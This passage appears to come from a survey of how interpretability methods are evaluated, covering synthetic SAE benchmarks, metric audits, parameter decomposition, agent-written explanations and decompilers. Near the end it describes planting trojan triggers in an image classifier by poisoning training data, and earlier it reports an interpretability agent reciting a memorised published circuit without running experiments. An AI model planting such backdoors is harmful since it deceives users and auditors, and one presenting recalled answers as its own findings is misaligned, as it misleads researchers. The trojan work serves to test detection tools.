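1. It draws one random number for each feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. The numbers are correlated, so some features tend to occur together. The thresholds make a few features common and most rare.
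2. It gives each active feature a random strength.
3. It enforces a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of a parent's four children can be active at a time. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant vector.

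About 34 features are active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

They use two main ground-truth scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the directions are right. It pairs latents with true features one to one, in the way that gives the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. The F1 score measures whether latents are active at the right times. It matches each latent with the feature closest to it and combines precision and recall into

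F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A latent could point in exactly the right direction but be active twice as often as its feature, including every time the feature is active. Its cosine similarity would be 1, but its precision would be 0.5 and its F1 score 0.67.

The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs struggle even when features are directions, which weakens the argument that SAEs fail on language models because the features there may not be directions. Having too few latents makes their test harder, because training then favors mixing several features into one latent. But that can't be the whole problem, since three of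 the four SAE types in the sanity-check study failed with exactly enough latents.

The results also match several findings from language models. Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents despite their poor reconstructions, BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well, and SAEs do worse than classifiers trained with labels. Allowing more active latents raises recall but lowers precision. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included hierarchy and correlation knowing that earlier work had linked both to SAE failures. The ranking of SAE types is better evidence, since they didn't build it in, and the overall pattern stayed the same when they varied the correlations, frequencies and depth of the hierarchy. They warn that nobody knows the right values of these settings for a real language model.

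### Finding out why an SAE fails

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used the benchmark to investigate matching-pursuit SAEs, which reconstruct activations very well but have poor latents. These SAEs pick the latent that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat this on what remains.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the only active feature points along (1, 0), but the matching-pursuit SAE has learned a latent with the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead. The SAE activates this latent at 0.8, which leaves a remainder of (0.36, −0.48). A second latent points along (0, −1). An encoder that compared each latent with the original activation would not activate this one, because the two are perpendicular. The matching-pursuit SAE compares it with the remainder instead and activates it at 0.48. This reduces the length of the error from 0.6 to 0.36, even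 though the second latent represents a feature that isn't present.

In a crowded space, some latent is more likely to match the remainder by chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of crowding by varying the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, and so more superposition, explained variance rose for matching-pursuit SAEs and fell for every other type of SAE. However, the MCC and F1 scores of the matching-pursuit SAEs fell. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, a researcher would have seen only the improved reconstruction.

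*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) also uses synthetic activations to help explain why many latents are "dead", meaning that they never become active. The same type of SAE had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but more than 70 per cent on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. Simon and colleagues suspected that the cause was dimensions with a large, nearly constant value. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A latent whose encoder weight on that dimension is −0.01 starts at about −10 on every input, so it never becomes active and gets no training signal.

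They defined γ as the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If latents start with random directions, the expected share that are negative on every input is

Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 activations. This gives practically no dead latents at γ = 1 and about 39 per cent at γ = 15. (In a TopK SAE, more latents die because they never rank among the top k.) The formula closely matched the results on synthetic activations, where Simon and colleagues could set γ themselves.

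They then measured γ in 454 model and layer combinations, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of latents that were negative on every input was 0.82. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the average activation before training reduced the share of dead latents at the start from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent. This is a stronger use of synthetic data than a benchmark score, because the synthetic experiment isolated a cause and results on real models then confirmed the prediction.

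### Checking the scores used on language models

Researchers who train SAEs on language models don't know the true features, so they rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked these scores by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while deliberately restricting what the SAEs could learn. One version kept the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

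| Score | Handicapped SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents, judged automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A high score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. However, the soft-frozen SAE can still learn to some extent, so some of its success could come from learning. A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can rotate until its similarity with that feature is 0.6 without exceeding the limit.

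In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined whether such scores at least rank SAEs correctly. He audited scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests for language models, and built synthetic versions of three of them.

- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept using only k latents. A good SAE should need few.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the N latents that matter most for recognising one class, such as one profession. It measures whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for related classes.
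- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is male. It then ablates the N latents most closely associated with the irrelevant attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five types and seven levels of sparsity. He then calculated the rank correlation between each score and the ground truth, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. As a control, he repeated sparse probing and TPP with the 12,288 rarest features, which SAEs with 4,096 latents are not expected to learn. On these features, a sound score should not correlate with SAE quality. The table gives the correlations with MCC.

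| Score | k = 1 or N = 10 | k = 4 or N = 100 | k = 16 or N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, control | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, control | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best. It also correlated well with MCC when the concept combined several features, such as "capital L or lowercase l". But it saturates. With 16 latents, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This fits with the handicapped SAEs' results, in that a score can rank SAEs in roughly the right order and still give good and mediocre ones nearly the same value.

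TPP was unrelated to MCC at its standard setting of N = 10. At every setting it correlated more strongly with MCC on the control features than on the features it should measure, and it correlated negatively with F1.

SCR looks acceptable at N = 10, but it ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above one that Chanin had constructed from the true features, with perfect directions and activations. On variants of the synthetic model, SCR's correlation with MCC at N = 10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

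Two other scores, autointerp and RAVEL, need real language, so Chanin could test them only on SAEs for real language models. Autointerp has one language model describe a latent and another predict from the description when the latent will be active. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something without altering related facts. Repeating the evaluation of one Gemma-2-2B SAE with different random seeds changed the autointerp score by about 0.5 per cent. RAVEL's overall score varied by 0.2 per cent, and the part that measures whether the intended fact changes varied by 2.8 per cent. Both scores are therefore fairly repeatable, but this does not show that they measure the right thing.

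The tests on Gemma-2-2B support the verdict on TPP and SCR. At N = 500, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either score. He considers sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five the most reliable score, but even it did not reliably distinguish variants of the same type of SAE.

### Networks that play board games

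Transformers trained on board games are a test case between synthetic activations and language models. They learn from data, but the rules of the game determine the state of the board after every move. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced this test bed with a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, but researchers could read the positions of the discs from its activations.

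*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used that network and a similar one for chess to evaluate SAEs. Its candidate features were statements such as "there is a white knight on f3", of which chess has 768 (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece). The paper scored SAEs in two ways.

Coverage finds the latent that best classifies each statement and averages the F1 scores of these latents. Board reconstruction can use several latents for the same statement. It uses 1,000 games to find every latent that is at least 95 per cent precise for some statement. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that a statement is true whenever any latent found for that statement is active, and compares the predicted board with the real one.

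| Best result | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe on the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The low scores on random networks show that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were detecting something the networks had learned. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained with the correct labels, did better than SAEs in every comparison, so SAEs missed information present in the activations.

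The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many latents represent combinations of pieces. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and ten latents each recognise ten of those positions, each latent responding to a different arrangement of pawns. Each latent has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, so the best F1 score is only 0.18, even though the ten latents together find the knight every time. Coverage is therefore low, but this is a failure only if the network itself has a single feature for the knight.

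Karvonen and colleagues chose the candidate features from their own knowledge of the games, and nobody knows whether the networks use those features as units. A probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it or treats it as a unit. The choice of description matters for the colour of the pieces, because these networks tend to represent whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is white or black. A latent for "my knight is on f3" would be active for a white knight on White's turn and a black one on Black's, so it would seem unreliable if the labels named colours. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only activations from just before White moves, when "mine" and "white" mean the same thing.

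The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends checking that a model represents a property before blaming an SAE for missing it. On 6 of 15 strategic concepts in the chess study, even linear probes scored below 0.95, and SAEs did worst on the same concepts. It is also possible to credit an SAE with finding a property that the model doesn't represent. At the first layer of the chess network, where probes find little information about the board, SAEs still reached a reconstruction score of 0.52 when the test included pieces on their starting squares. An SAE can presumably predict many of those pieces from how far the game has progressed.

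### Splitting up the weights

Features describe what a network represents but not how its weights compute. Parameter decomposition methods therefore split the weights into components, each meant to carry out one part of the computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which looks for components that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed only a few at a time. APD assumes that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. This is approximately true in the toy models used to test it, but whether it is true in larger networks is an open question.

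APD estimates from gradients how much each component matters. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, it then keeps only the highest-ranked components active. The user has to choose how many to keep, and the toy models showed that APD finds the right components only within a narrow range of settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, proposed a replacement, SPD, that does not need this number. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

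W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ,

where each piece reads one direction, V_c, and writes one direction, U_c. For every input, a small auxiliary network predicts the importance g of each piece, from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, and one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training requires the output to remain the same and penalises high values of g, so a piece should be rated important only if the network needs it for that input.

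The simplest test is a network that squeezes five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. W has two rows and five columns, w₁ to w₅, so

Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + x₄w₄ + x₅w₅.

If only the third feature is active, every term except x₃w₃ is zero, so the network needs only the third column for that input. The correct decomposition of W therefore has five components, each containing one column. The columns must overlap in direction because there are five of them in only two dimensions.

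Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD with 20 components. Five each matched one column, and the other 15 shrank to nearly zero. The average cosine similarity between the true columns and their closest components was 1.000, and the components had 99.3 per cent of the correct length on average. APD's components had about 90 per cent of the correct length.

A harder version of the test inserts a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the two steps. The network uses the whole matrix on practically every input, so the correct decomposition has two more pieces, the minimum needed to build the matrix. SAE-like methods tend to find finer features when given more latents, even in a simple linear step like this one. SPD found exactly seven pieces of noticeable size, while APD failed to find the correct decomposition.

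Researchers do not always agree on the ground truth, even in toy models. One network has to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD and SPD both found one component per function in the weights leading into the neurons. In the weights leading out, APD again found roughly one component per function, while SPD found one large component that the network uses as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure beforehand which answer was right. They now favour SPD's and think APD's resulted from a badly chosen setting.

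They have some evidence for this, since SPD's components reproduce the role of each neuron more accurately. But when they set SPD's penalty on importance too high, it produced about one component per function. They rejected that version because it reproduced the network's output poorly, which is a reasonable criterion. Still, this network's output weights can't independently test SPD if SPD's own result helped decide the correct answer.

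Researchers have since applied the method to models without known components. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version searches for the most damaging combinations of ablations, whereas SPD tries random ones. With no list of correct components, they examined how well the decomposed model reproduced the original's behaviour, whether people could interpret the components, and whether editing one by hand had the expected effect. They note that calling the components "ground truth" mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist in networks of this kind. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) cites the absence of ground truth and the computing power required as obstacles to decomposing the largest language models, and proposes decomposing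 only the weights involved in a chosen set of inputs.

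## Can known programs be used to grade written explanations?

The methods covered so far identify parts of a network, such as components, connections or directions, but not what each part does. If a circuit-finding method returns one MLP block and one attention head, a researcher still has to work out that the block detects the letter "x" and the head computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Researchers have begun to use language models to write these explanations in ordinary English. Precision and recall cannot score a written explanation, so a benchmark needs a correct explanation to compare it with and a way to judge whether the two agree.

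A test model's source program can provide the correct explanation of the model's components. InterpBench maps each variable in a program to the component that carries it in the trained network. In the program `frac_prevs`, the variable `is_x` maps to the MLP block in the first layer, and the variable `frac_prevs` maps to one attention head in the second. The program defines `is_x` as `tokens == "x"`, so anyone who can read that line can write a reference explanation for the MLP block without studying the network.

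### Describing a hidden function

An earlier benchmark, *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), used known programs to grade descriptions of single functions. It contained more than 2,000 generated functions. A tool could not see a function's code, but could try any input and look at the output before describing the function. Some functions were formulas, some edited text, and others worked with the meanings of words, for example by naming a country's capital unless the country was in South America.

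For formulas and text functions, the tool also had to write code that reproduced the function. A formula counted as solved if the tool's version g was close enough to the true function f:

average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)² < 0.1.

To grade each English description, a second language model read it and chose which of three input-output pairs matched it. One pair came from the hidden function and the other two from different functions.

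GPT-4, the best of the four language models tested, solved 23 per cent of the text functions when judged by its code and 82 per cent when judged by its descriptions. One function changes the last letter of a word to the next in the alphabet and then reverses the word, so "apple" becomes "flppa". A judge given the wrong description "reverses the word" would still pick "flppa" over "APPLE" and "bpple". The two Llama 2 models succeeded on the description test a third of the time, the same rate as guessing.

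The best agent failed to adequately describe 48 per cent of the functions. One formula dropped from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, which was enough to locate the drop, but reported that it happened between −6 and 0.

FIND is now mainly of historical interest because its language models are old. A more basic limitation is that a tool with access only to inputs and outputs cannot determine how a function computes its answer. For instance, it could not distinguish the two algorithms in the four-unit XOR network, because both give the same outputs. Later agents can examine the inside of the network. One of them, MAIA, came from the same MIT CSAIL group as FIND in 2024 and writes Python programs that combine interpretability tools.

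### AgenticInterpBench

Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench to grade explanations of components inside a network. For each of the 163 components in the benchmark's 84 circuits, they used the source program to write a short note on what the component does, and they gave the component one of five role labels.

| Label | What the component does | Type of component | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
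| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately, such as by squaring it | MLP block | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more values into one | MLP block | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects whether a token has some property | MLP block | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, such as by counting | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

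An agent receives the network, the list of components in the circuit, and example inputs and outputs. It must return a label and a note for each component, and a description of the whole task. It does not see the program or the reference description of the task.

A program can check the labels automatically, but a high score is less impressive than it looks because each label applies to only one type of component, and the agent knows which type it is looking at. An agent that called every MLP block a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would get 104 of the 163 labels right (64 per cent) without running any experiments.

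Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the written answers. Each gives a component note 0 points if it is wrong, 1 if partly correct and 2 if correct, and marks a task description as right or wrong. The benchmark keeps the lower of the two grades. Khan and colleagues chose this rule because they consider rewarding a false claim about a mechanism worse than marking down an incomplete one. The rule also limits the effect of a judge's bias towards its own answers.

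To check the judges, Khan and colleagues had two graduate students grade the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases in which two graders agree and c is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 90 per cent of cases and chance would produce 50 per cent, κ is 0.8. (For the three-point grades, they used a version that treats a one-point disagreement as less serious than a two-point one.)

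| Agreement (κ) | Component notes | Task descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two people, four models' answers | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Between people and judges, four models' answers | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Between people and judges, larger sample from two models | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The last two rows compare the lower human grade with the lower judge grade. The judges are therefore reasonable substitutes for these two people, though the first sample covers only 17 components.

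This agreement shows that people and judges apply the references similarly, but not that the references are correct. For example, one agent wrote that the attention head in `frac_prevs` attends mainly to positions containing "x". It received 1 point instead of 2 because the program gives all earlier positions equal weight. But SIIT, the method used to train the network, does not force the head to attend as the program does. An agent could therefore lose a point for correctly reporting an unusual attention pattern, so disputed details like this have to be checked in the trained network.

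### Observing, hypothesising and validating

Khan and colleagues also built HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), an agent that studies the components one at a time and can use different language models.

1. It plans what to observe, writes Python code to record activations or attention patterns, runs the code and summarises the results.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does. It does not see the five role labels yet, so they cannot influence the hypothesis.
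3. It designs an intervention to test the hypothesis, such as an ablation or an interchange intervention, and runs it. If the result contradicts the hypothesis or is ambiguous, the agent returns to step 2. It can try up to three hypotheses.
4. After going through all the components, it assigns the labels, writes the notes and describes the task.

HyVE used a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent to study the first MLP block in `frac_prevs`. The agent found that the block's output for "x" differed from its outputs for other letters by a vector of length about 2.65, while those other outputs differed from one another by only 0.04 to 0.07. It hypothesised that the block detects "x", then replaced the block's output at an "x" with its output at another letter. The model's answer changed almost as much as if the letter itself had changed, and the reverse swap also worked. The agent correctly labelled the block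 an indicator.

The results for the full benchmark were as follows.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of notes, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The notes are probably the best measure of whether an agent has understood the components. Qwen scored 67 per cent on labels, barely above the 64 per cent that the simple rule scores, and its poor notes suggest that it understood little. Even the best agents scored only about 0.6 on notes. These four language models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

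### Where the explanations go wrong

Most of the failures happened after the agent had formed a hypothesis. Khan and colleagues examined 17 components by hand and found that GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each based 16 of 17 hypotheses fully on their observations. Qwen did so for only seven and often added details that its observations did not support.

Testing the hypotheses was harder. One agent observed that an MLP block in a spam detector had high, stable activations, and proposed that the block collected information from previous tokens. An MLP block cannot do this alone, because it processes each position separately. The agent then planned to ablate the block and one of its neurons and see whether performance fell. A fall would show that the block mattered, but not that it collected information from previous tokens.

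Human graders gave GPT-5.4's planned tests the highest average mark, 1.71 out of 2, compared with 1.41 for Gemini's and 1.24 for Claude's. But nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, so many of its plans produced no evidence. Common errors included mismatched array sizes and miscounted positions after the start token. The marks for plans are also less reliable than those for notes, because the two human graders agreed on them much less often (κ = 0.37).

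Khan and colleagues then removed the testing stage to see how much it contributed. The share of correct task descriptions fell from 83 to 69 per cent for Gemini and from 75 to 65 per cent for Claude, but by only 3 points for GPT-5.4 and 1 point for Qwen. Testing helps, but an agent can get most of its score without it.

An agent can sometimes work out the task from the examples alone. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, 31 of the tasks without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did with the same language model, at about 77 per cent, although its labels and notes were worse. In 12 cases it only observed the network and never intervened, and in four it didn't load the network at all. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the mechanism. (Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an arithmetic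 circuit in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained language model.)

### Recalling the published answer

Benchmarks can also take their reference explanations from published studies of trained models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) did this with six circuits that researchers had analysed by hand. Its agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, seemed competitive with the human researchers. But when asked about the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, Claude listed the heads by layer and number and explained their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also showed signs of recalling the circuit.

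The agent's work gave little sign of this. Claude did not mention recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and its answers contained mistakes. On less famous circuits, it could often guess the answer. For example, on a task that requires tracking which object is in which box, Claude proposed an algorithm similar to the published one without studying the model.

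To find out whether the agent was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its experiments on the IOI circuit. They replaced each result with

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result,

so that α = 0 left it unchanged and α = 1 replaced it with noise. Accuracy hardly fell until α exceeded 0.7, and then fell sharply. The sharp fall shows that the agent did use its experiments, since memory alone would have been unaffected. The results at lower noise are harder to interpret, because the agent may have filled the gaps from memory or may simply have found the pattern despite the noise.

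Published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would disagree with the reference explanation.

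They propose a test that needs no reference. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should have little effect on the model's predictions. When an agent sorts heads into groups, heads in the same group should therefore be more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random ones scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The test can show that a grouping is sensible, but it does not check the agent's description of what each group does.

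AgenticInterpBench avoids some of these problems because its references come from source programs and no well-known papers have covered its circuits. Khan and colleagues also left out the IOI tasks because an agent might have memorized the answers. This protection is likely to weaken, since the InterpBench models have been public since 2024 and Khan and colleagues have released their reference explanations. Both may end up in the training data of future language models.

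Guessing is already possible because many of the tasks are standard exercises such as counting and sorting. Language models also wrote some of the source programs, including part of Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection, which is the source of most InterpBench programs. The benchmark also tells the agent which components belong to the circuit. An agent that recognises `frac_prevs` from the examples, and sees that the circuit is an MLP block followed by an attention head, could write the program and match its steps to the components without running the network.

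Researchers could prevent recall by writing new programs and keeping the resulting models private, which is practical because each model takes only hours to train. They could detect guessing by training two networks that produce the same outputs with different algorithms. An agent that relied on the examples could not tell which explanation belonged to which network.

### Turning weights back into programs

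A tool can try to recover a network's source program instead of describing the network in English. A program is more precise than a description, and a researcher can compare the recovered program directly with the original or run both on the same inputs. Compilers make it possible to train such a tool because they can produce as many pairs of programs and weights as needed.

Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, trained a network to predict the RASP programs of Tracr models from their weights. The network got up to 73 per cent of the programs' tokens right. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a decompiler on about 533,000 pairs of weights and programs. They generated the programs at random. Their generator started with a list of two variables, `tokens` and `indices`. At each step, it applied a random RASP operation to variables in the list and added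 the result. After a while it began to remove variables once it had used them, until only one remained as the output. They discarded programs that Tracr could not compile correctly or quickly.

The decompiler is a transformer. It takes each weight matrix as one token and generates the program in pieces, each naming an operation or one of its inputs. Thurnherr and Riesen tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways: predicting each piece when given all the correct earlier pieces, and predicting each piece using its own earlier predictions instead.

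| | Given the correct program so far | Working on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the source program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Behaves the same as the source program | 41% | 73% |

The paper's summary reports over 30 per cent identical and over 70 per cent equivalent, but these figures come from different columns. In practice, the decompiler would have to work on its own, so the relevant results are 26 per cent identical and 73 per cent equivalent. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that more of its programs work in this mode because it can keep later lines consistent with its own earlier choices. For example, a program can define two independent variables in either order. If the decompiler would have chosen the opposite order from the source program, giving it the source's first line may lead it to define the same variable twice.

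Some of the programs that behave the same differ only in trivial ways. In one case, either the source program or the decompiled one turned negative numbers positive, while the other replaced them with 0. The input was a count, which is never negative, so the results were the same. But programs that behave alike can also use different algorithms. About 60 per cent of the programs that Thurnherr and Riesen sampled from their training data gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5 per cent had identical code. The 73 per cent is therefore an upper limit on how often the decompiler recovered the mechanism.

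Compiled weights are unusually easy to read. Tracr builds every operation from a fixed library and keeps each variable in its own dimensions. When a selector compares two positions for equality, it writes equal numbers along the diagonal of a matrix and zeros elsewhere. When it selects all earlier positions, the numbers form a triangle. Baker points out that ordinary software could reverse these rules exactly, but it would work only on Tracr's output. A trained decompiler may have learned much the same rules.

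Training does not put weights in a standard arrangement. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* notes that neurons can swap places, along with their weights, without changing what a network does. A block with 50 neurons can therefore appear in 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, different orders. Tracr's rules determine the order, so the decompiler doesn't have to recognise the others. For a trained network, it would have to handle those other orders, as well as dense weights and variables that share dimensions.

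Baker planned to work up to trained networks, starting with compressed Tracr models and then using networks trained from scratch to imitate each layer of a compiled one. Thurnherr and Riesen also suggest compressed models as a next step. The size of their decompiler is another obstacle, since it has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the models it decompiles. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a different method to extract programs from small trained transformers. They rewrite each network as a program and use interventions to find a smaller part that is sufficient.

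## What can be tested by planting a behaviour in a larger model?

Compilers and constrained training mostly produce small networks, and Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model. To test a method on a larger network, researchers usually plant a new behaviour in an existing one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. They then give the network to people or software agents who do not know the behaviour, and count how often an interpretability method helps them identify it.

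Planting a behaviour in a larger model is a compromise, because the researcher then knows what the network does but not which components do it. Both half-correct reports on the four-unit XOR network would pass such a test, since each describes the network's outputs correctly.

### Trojans in image classifiers

A trojan is a planted link between a trigger in the input and a fixed wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They altered a small share of the training images or their labels and fine-tuned the network on the altered data. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

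| Type of trojan | Trigger | Training images altered | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture, such as a smiley, pasted into the image | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in a texture, such as wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph, such as a fork | 1 in 1,500 (label only) | 31–43% |

Casper and colleagues first tried 16 feature attribution methods, which mark the pixels that matter to a decision, on images that contained a patch trigger. Most did little better, if at all, than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the classifier. These methods also need an image containing the trigger, and someone looking for an unknown fault has no such image.

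Feature synthesis tools construct an image that makes the classifier give a chosen answer. For a network that labels photographs containing a fork as cicadas, a tool would search for images that raise the "cicada" score, and a person would look for anything fork-like in them.

The study compared seven existing tools and two new ones. For each tool, 100 people looked at its ten best images for every trojan and picked the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, and no single tool raised people's average score above 50 per cent. The better tools included three related methods that build on an image generator. People who saw the images from all nine tools did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No tool reliably helped people identify the triggers for the style trojans.

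Choosing from a list of eight options makes the scores higher than they would be for an auditor of a real system, who would have no such list. Casper and colleagues add that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, which may make trojans much easier to find than real faults. Their natural-feature trojans, which worked less than half the time, are perhaps the closest to a real fault.

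### Putting a compiled algorithm into GPT-2

A trojan has a known trigger and response but no known steps in between. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto tried to plant known steps as well. They wrote three programs in RASP, compiled them with Tracr and trained GPT-2-large to reproduce the compiled models' internal variables. One program checks whether brackets balance, treating each kind separately, so "[(])" counts as balanced. Another counts the letter "x", and the third adds two numbers of up to three digits.

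The training minimises a sum of three losses,

L = L_CE + L_ALG + L_KL.

L_CE rewards correct answers on the task, and L_KL keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to what they were. L_ALG does the injecting:

L_ALG = (1/k) Σᵢ [1 − cos(P hᵢ, cᵢ)].

Here hᵢ is GPT-2's residual stream after layer i, cᵢ is the compiled model's stream after the same layer, and k is the number of layers in the compiled model. P is a learned linear map from GPT-2's stream to the compiled model's smaller one. The loss is zero when P hᵢ points in the same direction as cᵢ at every layer. GPT-2's stream then contains the program's variables in a form that P can extract.

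GPT-2 could satisfy this loss by storing the variables without using them. During training, Vergara-Browne and Soto therefore kept only the part of the stream that P reads after layer k and replaced the rest with activations from another example. Later layers could then get information about the current example only from the part that P reads.

The finished models scored 99.9 per cent on brackets, 99.2 on counting and 95.0 on addition, and their predictions on unrelated text hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning, without L_ALG or the replacement step, did slightly better on all three tasks. But the researchers could apply P and read off intermediate variables, such as the number of opening brackets so far, only in the injected models.

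Adding noise to the directions that hold the final answer damaged the bracket model more than adding noise to the same number of random directions, so later layers seem to read the answer from there. This is weaker evidence that the model uses the steps before the answer. GPT-2 could compute the answer another way and still store the intermediate variables, because L_ALG rewards storing them whether or not the model uses them. An interchange intervention on an intermediate variable would show whether the model uses it.

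Inputs unlike the training data give a further check, because the compiled program's behaviour on them is known.

| Test | Compiled program | Injected GPT-2 | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets: last bracket missing | Correct | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets: a kind not seen in training | Not supported | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting: only "x" in the text | Correct | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting: every "y" replaced with "z" | Correct | 4.6% | 3.0% |
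| Addition: carrying through every digit, as in 299 + 1 | Correct | 47.8% | 49.1% |

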